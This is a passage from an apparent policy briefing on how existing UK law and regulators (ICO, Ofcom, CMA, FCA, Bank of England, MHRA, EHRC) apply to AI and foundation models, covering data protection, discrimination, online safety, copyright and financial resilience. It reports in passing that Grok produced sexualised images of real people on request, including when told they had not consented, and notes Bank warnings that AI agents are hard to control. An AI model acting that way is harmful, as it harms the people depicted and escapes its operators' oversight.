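| Bank of England, including the Prudential Regulation Authority | Soundness of banks and insurers; financial stability | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000; Bank of England Act 1998 | Unlimited fines; loss of permission to trade |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition and consumer protection | Competition Act 1998; Enterprise Act 2002; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover; orders to block a merger or sell part of a business |
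| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medicines and medical devices | Medical Devices Regulations 2002; Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 | Removal of a device from the market; prosecution |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Discrimination and human rights | Equality Acts 2006 and 2010 | Formal notice of an unlawful act; court orders. It cannot fine |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Safety at work | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Immediate ban on a dangerous activity; prosecution, with unlimited fines or prison |

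Some of these sanctions are severe even for a very large company, but training or releasing a powerful model does not by itself trigger them. The EHRC has the weakest sanctions of the eight regulators, although discrimination is one of the best-known harms of AI. If Ms Smith, the rejected applicant in the government's example, asked the EHRC for help, it could support her case or investigate the employer, but it could not fine anyone.

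The regulators also deal with different parts of government. The Treasury is responsible for the law on financial regulation, the health department oversees the MHRA, the Department for Work and Pensions oversees the HSE, and DBIST oversees the CMA. Ofcom's work on telecoms and online safety now falls under DCMS. The office that sponsors the EHRC moved to the housing department in July 2026. The Cabinet Office did not say in its fact sheet who had taken over data protection policy. Ministers influence regulators through appointments, budgets and legislation, but generally cannot tell them how to decide a case.

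The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the legal landscape was "patchy and confused" and that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI. It wanted a new AI regulator. Four of the eight regulators have set up their own forum, which is the closest thing Britain has to such a body.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in July 2020, and the FCA joined in April 2021. Its members research new technologies together, compare their plans, and try to give companies consistent advice. From April 2024 they ran a year-long pilot of an AI and Digital Hub, with about £2 million from the government. If a firm's product raised questions for more than one regulator, the firm could submit them once and get a joint answer. The advice was informal, and no member had to follow it in a later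 investigation.

The forum cannot bind its members because it has no statutory powers. Parliament gave each regulator its own duties, and each must make its own decisions under them. If Ofcom dropped a case only because the other three had outvoted it, a court could find that it had failed to exercise its own judgement. Legislation could require the members to cooperate or set rules for settling conflicts, but it would have to specify whose duty came first when two laws required different things.

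The Bank of England, the MHRA, the EHRC and the HSE are outside the forum. They can work with its members one to one, as the Bank does constantly with the FCA, but the arrangement is weakest when an AI problem raises both digital and non-digital issues. For example, a company that wants to check a recruitment tool for racial bias may need data about applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. Such a check concerns both the data protection regulator, which belongs to the forum, and the EHRC, which regulates discrimination and does not belong to it.

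### What the regulators said they lacked

The plans that regulators published in spring 2024, at the Conservative government's request, are the best starting point for judging their capacity. Most of the large regulators thought existing law covered much of the AI in their field. The FCA pointed to its rules on treating customers well and holding senior managers responsible, and the HSE pointed to employers' general duty to control risks, whatever the technology. These answers are unsurprising, since the government had asked regulators how they would apply five principles within their existing powers.

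The MHRA made the clearest request for a change in the law, on medical devices. It said manufacturers could put many AI products on the market in the lowest risk class without an independent assessment, and that it planned to move many of them into higher classes. New regulations could close this gap in its powers. The CMA was waiting for what became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which allowed it to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court.

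Regulators' resources differed widely. Ofcom counted more than 100 technology specialists in its data and technology teams, including about 60 AI experts. The EHRC told the government that it had to choose its AI work carefully. Its entire annual budget had been £17.1 million since 2016, and inflation had substantially reduced its value. A headcount and a budget aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to affect which harms get investigated. The government's £10 million fund could help to narrow it, but in May 2024 the Commons science committee judged the sum clearly insufficient, comparing it with the leading AI developers' UK revenues.

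The plans are now more than two years old. The regulators were also describing themselves, and a regulator has reasons to sound capable when a minister is considering whether to create a rival. Resources were still a concern in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights included regulators' funding and technical expertise in its discussion of the limits of regulatory action.

### The AI Growth Lab

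The government's main new idea for the sector-led approach since the election has been to relax some rules. In October 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, proposed an AI Growth Lab. Firms in an ordinary regulatory sandbox usually have to obey existing law, but in the Growth Lab the authorities could suspend or alter particular rules for a limited time while a firm tested an AI product under supervision in real conditions. For instance, if a rule required a qualified person to make a certain check, the lab might let software make it during a trial. Ministers could then use the results to decide whether to change the rule permanently.

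DSIT suggested starting with fields such as healthcare, transport, professional services and robotics in manufacturing. It asked for views on whether central government should run the lab or a lead regulator should run each test. It also proposed barring the lab from relaxing consumer protection, safety rules, fundamental rights, workers' protections or intellectual property rights.

A supervised trial would produce better evidence than a prediction about whether an old rule is still needed. But many of the rules that slow down AI in hospitals or on the roads are there for safety, so the lab may have little of importance to relax if it keeps strictly to its limits. Interpreting those limits loosely would put patients and passengers at risk. Supervision would also take up the time of specialists, whom the weaker regulators lack.

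The lab would mainly help companies that build or use AI products in regulated industries. It would help developers of frontier models less, because they have no specific British safety duties to be exempted from.

DSIT's call for evidence on the Growth Lab closed on 2 January 2026. The full proposal needs legislation because it would suspend parts of existing Acts. The "regulation for growth Bill", which a minister mentioned to the Lords in July, would be a suitable place for the power to do this. But DSIT, which designed the lab, no longer exists, and the Cabinet Office did not say in its July fact sheet who had inherited the proposal. Narayan's profile includes the AI Growth Zones but not the Growth Lab, although his responsibility for AI policy probably covers it.

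## How data protection, equality, online safety and copyright law apply to a foundation model

Data protection, equality, online safety and copyright law apply in every industry, so together they are the closest Britain has to a general AI law. Each applies when a company does something specific, such as collecting personal data or copying a photograph.

### Personal data in training

The UK GDPR, which Britain kept from EU law, applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing. Developers train large language models on text from across the web, including news stories, forum posts and staff pages, so they process data about millions of people even if they have no interest in any of them. The main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to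 use the data. The developer is the controller for training. Count Your Pennies, the accountancy firm in the government's example, is the controller for the job applications it runs through its shortlisting tool.

A controller needs a lawful basis for processing personal data. Developers cannot realistically ask everyone on the web for consent, and the ICO concluded in December 2024, after consulting on generative AI, that "legitimate interests" was the only basis available for training on scraped data. A developer relying on it must identify a legitimate interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The ICO doubted that scraping was always necessary, since publishers can collect data openly and license it. It also pointed out that people who do not know about the scraping cannot object. The balancing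 is especially difficult for foundation models, because the developer must weigh the effects on people before it knows what its customers will do with the model.

In practice, the ICO has relied more on negotiation than on bans. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train its models on British users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. Meta went ahead that September with a simpler form for users to object. The ICO said it would monitor the training but had not approved it.

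Lawyers also disagree about whether a finished model contains personal data. Its parameters are numbers, and nobody can look up a name in them, but researchers have got models to repeat names, addresses and phone numbers from their training data. If the parameters hold personal data, anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model is processing that data, and people can ask for access to their data or for its erasure. Removing one person's details from the parameters may mean retraining the model, so developers usually filter the output instead, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

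The Hamburg data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, decided that December that the answer depends on how likely someone is to extract the data. Neither opinion binds Britain. The ICO says models can contain personal data, which seems right given that experiments have extracted such data from them. However, it leaves each developer to assess its own model.

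The ICO can demand information and have data deleted, besides imposing the sanctions described in the previous section. It uses these powers against large technology companies. Mondaq's *Children's Online Safety* (2026) reported that the ICO had fined the discussion site Reddit £14.47 million for unlawfully processing children's data. That case concerned a platform's treatment of its own users, not the training of a model.

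The UK GDPR covers a foreign company if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in Britain or to monitoring their behaviour there. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of photographs of faces, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the ICO did have jurisdiction. A developer of a language model could still argue that scraping and training abroad are too remote from the chatbot it later sells in Britain for the UK GDPR to cover them.

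The ICO can act more easily against a deployer than a developer. When Snap launched My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, the ICO investigated Snap's assessment of the risks to users. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap completed a fuller assessment. Even against a developer, the ICO's authority extends only to personal data, so it does not cover a model's ability to help someone make a weapon or to escape its operator's control.

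### Automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone only if a contract required it, the law authorised it, or the person explicitly consented. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to make such decisions on most lawful bases, including legitimate interests. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

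The Act applies these safeguards where there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. Ms Smith is entitled to them if Count Your Pennies rejects everyone below a certain score, but not if a manager properly considers each application with the score in view. A manager who clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon falls between these cases. That arrangement is probably the most common and the hardest for an outsider to prove.

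The new rule relies more on individuals to object after a decision has been made, though the government reasonably argued that the old one discouraged harmless automation. These duties all fall on the organisation making the decision, not the developer, even if the developer's training data caused the bad result.

### Equality law and the problem of proof

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on nine protected characteristics, including race, sex, disability and age. It binds employers, service providers and public bodies, whatever tools they use. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A biased model more often produces indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. For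 example, a shortlisting tool that marks applicants down for career breaks may disadvantage women even if it never processes an applicant's sex.

Under the Equality Act 2010, the developer of a foundation model is rarely liable when another organisation uses the model to discriminate, so the claim is usually against the deployer. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly helps someone else to discriminate, but a company selling a general model to thousands of customers will seldom know what one employer's tool does. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the British public is a service provider and must not discriminate in that service.

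A claimant first has to discover that software was involved. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard of systems that had flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and of prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. People in either setting are unlikely to see how the system works. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) wrote in *AI & Human Rights* that people do not currently need to be told when AI is used in a decision about them. That is too broad, because the safeguards for fully automated decisions include notifying the person, but it is close to the truth where a human makes the final choice.

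The claimant then needs evidence. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2021, in *Royal Mail v Efobi*, that the claimant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. A tribunal can then presume discrimination, and the employer must disprove it. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical and management jobs at Royal Mail. He lost his case partly because he had no evidence about the people who got them. Ms Smith would have the same difficulty, because to show that the tool disadvantages a group she would need other applicants' results, which the accountancy firm or its supplier holds. A foundation model makes this harder, because its answers can change with the wording of a prompt, and by the time of the hearing its developer may have replaced the version that rejected her.

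A model's opacity can also hurt the employer, because once the burden of proof has shifted, the employer cannot disprove discrimination by saying that nobody knows why the model scored the claimant so low. The tribunal can award uncapped compensation, but it cannot order a developer that is not a party to the case to retrain its model.

Claims of this kind often settle before a court can clarify the law. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, lost access to the Uber Eats app after facial recognition checks failed to match his photographs. The checks used Microsoft's technology, but he sued Uber Eats, with funding from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a union. The company paid him a settlement in 2024, which set no legal precedent.

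Public bodies, unlike private employers, have a further duty to consider in advance how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the court did not accept that as an excuse for the police. The judgment gives public buyers good reason to demand evidence from suppliers, though a police force has much less bargaining power over the developer of a leading foundation model than over a specialist contractor.

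### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services and places duties on their providers. Parliament designed it mainly for social media and search engines. According to Ofcom (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

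The Online Safety Act can cover only part of what a chatbot does. If the chatbot searches the web, search engine duties apply to the results, but an image it generates without searching is generally outside the Act unless users can share it with one another. A social network therefore has duties if a user posts an illegal picture there, while a company whose standalone chatbot made the same picture for one person in a private conversation may have none under the Act. A provider of pornographic images also needs effective age checks.

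The distinction has little to do with harm. A man who generates a nude image of a colleague has done her some of the harm before he posts it anywhere. Many people also use these services. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* found that 81% of British children aged 8 to 17 had used one in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. People can use it on its own or through its account on the social network X, which replies publicly to posts asking for images. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* described a study in which the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days. About 53% of the images of people showed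 them in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Around 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used another AI model to classify the images, so the figures, especially those for age, are estimates.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took appropriate steps to keep illegal images from British users, and removed them quickly. According to Ofcom, X said by 15 January that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

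Most lawyers thought X was within the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* called this clear, because X lets users share content and having a chatbot on the platform does not change that. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* noted that a platform's duties concern user-generated content, which may not include posts from an account the provider controls. But the Act counts material that users produce with software as their own, as Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act* noted. That seems to cover an image made when a user tells Grok to undress someone, but the image appears under Grok's name, so X could argue on appeal that it is not user-generated.

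On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act did not cover them. It could only consider whether xAI had proper age checks for pornography. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site on that ground, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). Age checks protect children from seeing the images but do not protect the adults shown in them.

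The ICO also opened an investigation of X and xAI that day. It can ask questions that Ofcom cannot, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data wherever the chatbot runs. Ofcom reported that the ICO would examine how the companies developed Grok as well as how they deployed it, including whether they had built in safeguards against harmful images. A finding against xAI could affect other developers, because many image models learn from photographs of people who never agreed to it.

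By October 2026 Ofcom had finished gathering evidence on X and was deciding whether the company had broken the law, but it had not issued a provisional decision. Ofcom had found that accounts without verified ages could still reach some pornography on X, and the company fixed this. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company and order changes. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to cut the site off from its advertisers and payment providers.

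Ofcom also got changes it had no power to order. After talks with the regulator, xAI restricted standalone Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothes, and it later blocked pornographic images for users with British internet addresses. This gives some support to voluntary regulation, but xAI acted during an international scandal, while a related investigation was open, and it can reverse the first restriction without breaking the Act. The restrictions also may not have worked fully. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International) cited a Reuters investigation that found Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when told they had not consented.

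### Criminal law on images and image generators

Criminal law has changed faster than regulation. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one, has been an offence since 6 February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) pointed out that the proposals put responsibility on the individual and did not originally make the AI models themselves illegal.

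The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, added offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse images. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that these offences apply to companies as well as individuals. The offence on child abuse images concerns tools made or adapted to generate such images, so it fits a specialist model, perhaps adapted from an open-weight one, much better than a general model that users misuse.

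On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Regulation suits a general-purpose model better than a criminal offence does, because no developer can guarantee that a determined user will never get an illegal output. A regulator can consider whether the developer took reasonable precautions, whereas a badly drafted offence could criminalise even a careful company.

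### Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026

In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to close the loopholes. His amendment gave ministers a power to later require chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content, although Ziady reported for CNN that the amendment would itself impose that requirement. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that ministers wanted this power because the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI, which left services unregulated if they drew answers only from their own model and did not let users share content.

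Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Secretary of State amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulations. The power is for reducing the risk of harm to people in Britain from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist the Online Safety Act's "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud. An AI service is any internet service that can generate content with AI, so the regulations could cover a private chatbot with no search function, which the present law does not.

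The regulations could require providers to assess the risk of illegal content and design their services to reduce it, report child abuse material, act against fraudulent advertisements, and pay fees to Ofcom. They could also give Ofcom the same powers over AI services that it has over social networks, including powers to demand information and impose fines. Some rules could be stricter for chatbots than for social networks, because ministers may extend duties to every kind of illegal content where a social network's duty covers only the priority kinds. The regulations can apply to foreign services with links to Britain. They can also change how the Act treats automated tools and bots, which would let ministers settle the doubt about Grok's own posts.

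Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* emphasised that the power is broad enough to let ministers rewrite any provision of the Act on illegal AI content. Parliament can reject the regulations but cannot amend them, so it has less control than it would over a bill. The case for accepting this is that regulations can be made faster than a bill can be passed, but that case weakens the longer ministers leave the power unused.

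It still covers only illegal content and crime, not bias, bad medical advice, or an AI agent that breaks into a computer without anyone intending it. Because it concerns services, a company such as OpenAI that runs its own chatbot would have duties as the provider, but a developer that only publishes an open-weight model for others to run is probably not providing an AI service. The duties would then fall on whoever builds a service with the model, and on nobody if a user runs it at home.

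According to Rough, ministers had not used the power by 12 October 2026. On 24 November, Ofcom still described illegal content duties for chatbot providers as something the government planned. A related provision, section 249, requires ministers to report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December unless they publish draft regulations first.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) promised to keep under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content, and to stop other chatbots offering children sexual role-play. It also promised further regulations within a year of July 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026), the government has also announced compulsory breaks for children using chatbots and is considering banning chatbots that pose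 a serious threat to children.

### Copyright and Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright has no regulator. The owner of a work can sue anyone who copies a substantial part of it in Britain without permission, and a court can award damages and order the copying to stop. Training normally involves copying, because the developer has to download the works first. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has an exception for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research, so commercial training in Britain usually needs licences. British law does not apply to the copying if a company trains its model abroad.

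Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, claiming that it had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped that claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). Stability's London head office did not bring training done abroad under British copyright law. The judge, Joanna Smith, observed that Getty might be able to sue where the training happened, but that "there is no basis for that case in this jurisdiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

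Getty's remaining copyright argument was based on a rule against pirated goods. Someone who knowingly imports an "infringing copy" into Britain can be liable even if another person made it abroad. An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because making it involved copying Getty's photographs, and that it was therefore an infringing copy when British users downloaded it.

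The High Court rejected Getty's secondary copyright claim against Stability AI on 4 November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the judgment, the court accepted that an article need not be a physical object and that a download can count as an import. But it held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because, on the evidence, its parameters had never contained Getty's photographs. The judge did find that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks in a few cases where early versions of the model reproduced Getty's watermarks.

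The ruling depends on what Getty chose to argue. Burges Salmon, a law firm, pointed out that Getty had not claimed the model stored its pictures. A claimant who could show that a model had memorised works might do better. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. German judgments do not bind British courts, but the different outcome suggests that evidence of memorisation could be decisive.

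In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a question no British court had considered before. As of September 2026, the law firm CMS's case tracker listed no later step. If Getty wins, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could itself be an infringing copy, and CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* noted that this could affect anyone importing one. But Taylor Wessing (2026) identified a large exception. When customers in Britain use a model on servers abroad, its parameters never enter the country, so there is presumably nothing to import. A Getty win would then mainly affect open-weight models, which users can download, and change little for the biggest commercial developers, which mostly keep their models on their own servers.

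The government has not decided how copyright law should treat AI training. In December 2024 it proposed letting developers train on any work whose owner had not opted out, along with transparency rules for training data. Musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly, and only about 3% of respondents to the online questionnaire supported the proposal. After a dispute in the House of Lords, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left copyright law unchanged but required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment. They published both in March 2026, dropping their preference for the opt-out without adopting an alternative.

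A new copyright exception would make it easier to train models in Britain, and a stricter licensing rule would mainly affect the few companies that train them there. Neither would help a British photographer whose work a developer has copied in another country. To help the photographer, Parliament would have to attach conditions to selling a model in Britain. The EU has done this by requiring developers who supply its market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

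## How financial, medical and competition regulators handle general-purpose models

The sector-led approach is strongest where a regulator already supervises firms closely, as in banking, or controls which products go on sale, as in medicine. In both fields, regulators have strong legal powers over companies that put a foundation model to a regulated use, and much weaker powers over the company that trained it. Competition law can apply to that company directly, but it addresses market power rather than model safety.

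### A bank that uses a foundation model

The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank that uses a foundation model to answer customers' questions about their mortgages is therefore responsible for a misleading reply, whether an employee or the model wrote it. If the service is important to its business, the bank must also investigate the supplier, secure contractual rights to information and audit, and plan for the supplier's failure.

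Individual managers are responsible too. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created after the financial crisis, a bank must name a senior manager for each main area of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulators can fine or ban the manager unless the manager took reasonable steps to prevent it. This applies even if the bank bought the model from another company. What counts as reasonable is less clear when the manager cannot inspect the model and its developer cannot fully explain its answers.

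Larger banks must also follow the model risk principles issued in 2023 by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. A bank must list its models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the builders check them, and monitor them in use. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the principles apply to any technology but deliberately cover factors relevant to AI.

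These checks suit a credit-scoring model that a bank built from its own data. With a foundation model, the bank can test the answers but usually cannot examine the training data, and the developer may change the model after the bank has tested it. When the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed firms in 2024, 75% used AI, and foundation models made up 17% of the uses they reported. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A new survey was due in 2026.

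### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The Commons Treasury Committee, which examines the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. It accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to harm. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers should understand it. The committee also wanted stress tests to examine how firms would withstand a severe market shock set off by automated systems.

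The committee's other main demand was that the Treasury bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision by the end of 2026. Parliament had provided the powers in 2023, but the Treasury had not used them. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) quoted the committee's complaint that it was "not clear to us" why the Treasury had been so slow.

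In April the committee published the authorities' replies, which mostly defended the existing rules. The Treasury said firms already had to manage the risks of technology, including AI, and that it was gathering evidence on which suppliers to supervise (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA had long argued that it did not need new rules for AI. A week after the committee's report, the FCA launched a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance under Sheldon Mills, who had led its work on consumers and competition.

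Breeden rejected the phrase "wait and see", citing the model risk principles, regular meetings with firms, a joint forum with industry, and work with the AI Security Institute on frontier AI agents. She partly met the committee's request on stress tests. The Bank was analysing how AI might affect the economy and markets, and would use the results in its wider stress testing. It was also working to include AI scenarios in its cyber exercises, and was studying with foreign counterparts whether AI trading agents might all sell at once and deepen a market fall.

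Her list answers the charge of inactivity, but much of it is monitoring, research and discussion. She argued that this was proportionate because firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but warned that the risk could grow quickly. By the end of June she had signalled a need for rules specific to AI agents. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) quoted her as saying that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve every action. Under the senior managers regime, a named person is still accountable when an agent makes a bad payment, but the regime does not provide a way to stop the payment in time.

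### Critical third parties

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gives the Treasury the power that the committee wanted it to use. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, through secondary legislation, if the supplier's failure or disruption could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then supervise the designated suppliers together.

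A designated supplier must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The regulators' rules also require it to manage risks from its own suppliers and to plan for ending a service in an orderly way. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026) notes that the regulators can gather information and make rules that apply only to these suppliers. They can publicly censure a supplier that breaks the rules, impose conditions on it, or stop it from serving financial firms. A complete ban would be hard to use because it would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

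The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026, covering the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft that serve Europe, and Oracle's British company. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software and payments technology. The Treasury reportedly expected the total to remain small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The EU had already made 19 designations under its equivalent law by July.

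None of the nine is primarily a foundation model developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. The Treasury has therefore met the committee's demand to designate cloud suppliers, but only partly met its demand to designate AI suppliers. The committee welcomed the first designations but noted that the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

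Breeden told the committee that the Treasury could legally designate an AI supplier if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. This depends on how much the financial system relies on the supplier. The supplier of an older model that many banks build into their payment systems might therefore qualify, while the supplier of a very capable model that few banks use would not.

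Financial regulators may already supervise some foundation models indirectly. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their cloud platforms, including models that other companies trained. But the regulators oversee only the services of a designated company that matter to the whole financial system, so a cloud company's model service comes under the regime only if it is one of these. Even then, the duties fall on the cloud company, which would have to get what it needed from the developer by contract.

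Designating a developer would give the regulators direct access to information about outages, security and planned changes to its model service. For instance, they could ask how it would warn banks before withdrawing a version. Banks need that warning because they cannot always switch models as easily as data centres. Form3 runs its payments service across several clouds so that payments continue if one fails. But a bank that switched models would have to repeat its tests, because the replacement may answer the same question differently.

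The regime's purpose is to keep services running, so it would be poorly suited to judging the model itself. It could cover a faulty update that disrupted many banks, but probably not a model that ran reliably while giving women worse mortgage advice. It also would not give the regulators a say in whether the developer should release a model that could help criminals attack a bank.

### The Bank's warning of November 2026

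Such attacks were one of the Bank of England's main concerns by the autumn. Its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, published the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. The report warned that frontier AI had continued to advance since July, notably in AI agents and open-weight models, and that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control, individually or in groups. These developments had made cyber and operational risks more prominent. Shared technologies and suppliers were also tying financial firms more closely together, so a problem at one could spread to others.

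The warning deals with two problems that need different remedies. If many banks depend on one supplier, the Treasury can designate that supplier and regulators can press banks to arrange alternatives. Milliken and Seers reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on a single provider. But if a criminal runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no supplier to designate, and regulators can do little except make banks harder to attack. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, cited evidence from the AI Security Institute that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced models.

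They had begun to do that in May, when the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI. It covered governance, fixing software weaknesses, suppliers, protection, and recovery after an attack. The Bank has also considered cyber exercises in which an attack hits many firms at once and leaves them less time to respond. A bank can follow all this advice without affecting how a developer trains or releases its next model. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release, which the Bank has no power to order.

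### When software becomes a medical device

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA determines this "intended purpose" from the product's label, instructions and advertising. An app sold to detect skin cancer from photographs is a medical device, but a camera that can take the same photographs is not.

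A general chatbot does not usually count as a medical device. Its developer offers it for writing, coding and answering questions, and often warns users in the terms of use not to rely on it for medical advice. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said that a general-purpose language model with no medical claims is unlikely to be a device, but that one adapted or directed to a medical purpose is likely to be. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it did not initially offer it in Britain.

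The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer if the rest of the product or its advertising makes medical claims, so a company could not avoid the law by adding a disclaimer to a product sold as a "pocket GP". The harder case is a developer that makes no medical claims but knows that many people ask its chatbot about their symptoms. Under the present test, how people use the product carries little weight.

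Researchers at Oxford led by Andrew Bean gave about 1,300 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods. Some participants left out important details, and others failed to pick the right suggestion from the answer. The experiment used models from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer ones, but it shows why testing a model without users is not enough. Medical device law could require a manufacturer to test its product with the people who will use it, but this requirement does not apply to a general chatbot.

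Parliament or ministers could base the test on foreseeable use instead. That would cover the chatbots that people already consult, but it could also classify search engines and online encyclopaedias as medical devices, and the MHRA would have to assess products that change every few weeks. A narrower rule might apply only when a chatbot gives someone a personal diagnosis or recommends a treatment. Developers might then make their chatbots refuse to do either, which would leave some people with worse information than they have now.

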